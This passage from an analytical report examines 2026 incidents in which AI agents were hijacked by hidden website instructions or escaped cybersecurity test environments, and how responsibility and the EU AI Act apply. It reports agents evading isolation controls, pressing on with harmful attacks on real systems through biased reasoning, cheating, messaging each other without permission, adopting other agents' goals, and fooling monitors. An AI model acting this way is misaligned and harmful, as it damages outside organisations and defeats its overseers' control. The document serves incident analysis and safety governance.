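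Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case in which hidden instructions on a website got Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. They classify it as misuse, which they define to include hijacking an agent someone else operates. That definition avoids the difficulty in Google DeepMind's scheme, where misuse may require the harmful instruction to come from the system's own user.

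### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had entered external computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests measured how well models could break into simulated targets, so the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

| Tests | How the agents reached the internet | Causes named in the official accounts |
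|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in an environment built by the company Irregular | Somebody had left access open by mistake | At first an operational failure, later also misalignment |
| OpenAI's internal tests | The agents got round controls meant to isolate them | Misalignment, missing safeguards and a weak response to early warnings |
| The UK AI Security Institute's | The institute gave them access on purpose | Unsanctioned behaviour, possibly encouraged by unclear rules about using the internet |

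Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports three cases found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, since the models arguably had reasonable grounds to think the real systems were part of the exercise.

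In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. It attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Its experiments explain the change. Claude Mythos 5 had released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Researchers restarted it from points midway through that run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a false belief that the internet was not real had been the whole explanation, the clearer signs should have made more difference. Claude Opus 4.7, by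 contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

The same kind of mistake in the test environment exposed different weaknesses in different models. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The July account was right that isolation would have prevented them, but wrong to treat this as a reason to doubt that the models were at fault. The new diagnosis led Anthropic to add tests for these behaviours, in addition to securing its test environments. In one simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

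OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It names four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

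The adopted goals resemble a robustness problem. One agent hesitated because it recognised that it had no authority to act on an outside company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. The message was an outside hazard to the first agent, much like the stranger's email in mishap A, but someone assessing the whole group of agents would say it came from inside. OpenAI lists the behaviour under misalignment, but part of its remedy is to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which also defends against prompt injection.

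For Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers who exploited weaknesses in its software. The incident was therefore a failure of alignment at OpenAI and a failure of security at Hugging Face. OpenAI had far more power to prevent it. The company found that using the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. Its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would also have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running.

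The British tests differ because nobody had intended to keep the agents offline. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to a post by OpenAI (2026), two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the tests. The institute had named several systems as off limits but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. It could have written clearer rules or given the agents access only to the tools they needed. The developers could have trained their models to ask before acting on somebody else's systems.

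It is hard to say which duty in the AI Act applies to these cases. Article 15 does not, because the models were not high-risk systems in use and the article is not yet in force. The cybersecurity duty on developers of general-purpose models is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model rather than to protect outsiders from it. The duty to reduce systemic risks fits better. It covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the voluntary code of practice that explains it lists loss of control as a risk that every such developer must assess. The code also lists a model copying itself out of the developer's control as a security concern, so its security concerns are not limited to human attackers.

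However, Nolte and colleagues point to a provision that exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but these testers had meant to confine the attacks to simulations. It would be easier to claim for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already previewed. An outside organisation suffers the same damage in either case, which is a good reason to interpret the exemption narrowly.

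### Clear responsibility and mixed causes

Naming a category of problem can help an organisation act faster by making clear who should handle it. When researchers reported EchoLeak, Microsoft already had people whose job was to repair vulnerabilities. A company that classed every problem as "AI safety" might spend the first days of an incident deciding who was responsible. Separate teams can also develop skills that few people have together, such as securing networks and testing whether a model reasons honestly.

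OpenAI's account shows what can happen when a repair fixes a vulnerability but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July were not aware of the board or did not appreciate its significance. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate and were online again.

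OpenAI does not say that a formal boundary between security and alignment teams caused the delay, and poor communication can occur within a single team. But classifying the events of 5 July as a security incident, though correct, is incomplete because it leaves out the reason they were likely to happen again.

Defences can also fail at the boundary between the two subjects. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An alignment team might work on the biased reasoning and leave the monitor to others, while a security team might test the monitor only against human attackers. Someone has to be responsible for testing the monitor and the model's reasoning together.

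Giving one person authority over the whole incident seems better than abolishing the categories. OpenAI has since clarified when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not first have to decide whether the cause is an attacker, a broken control or the model's own behaviour.

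Anthropic took a similar approach to dividing responsibility between companies. Although Irregular had built the test environment, Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If every company involved did this, some would spend money duplicating one another's checks, but the repairs would depend less on the companies first agreeing whose hazard it was. The same approach would suit the firm and its supplier. The supplier could retrain the assistant while the firm limited the assistant's permissions, without either waiting for the other.
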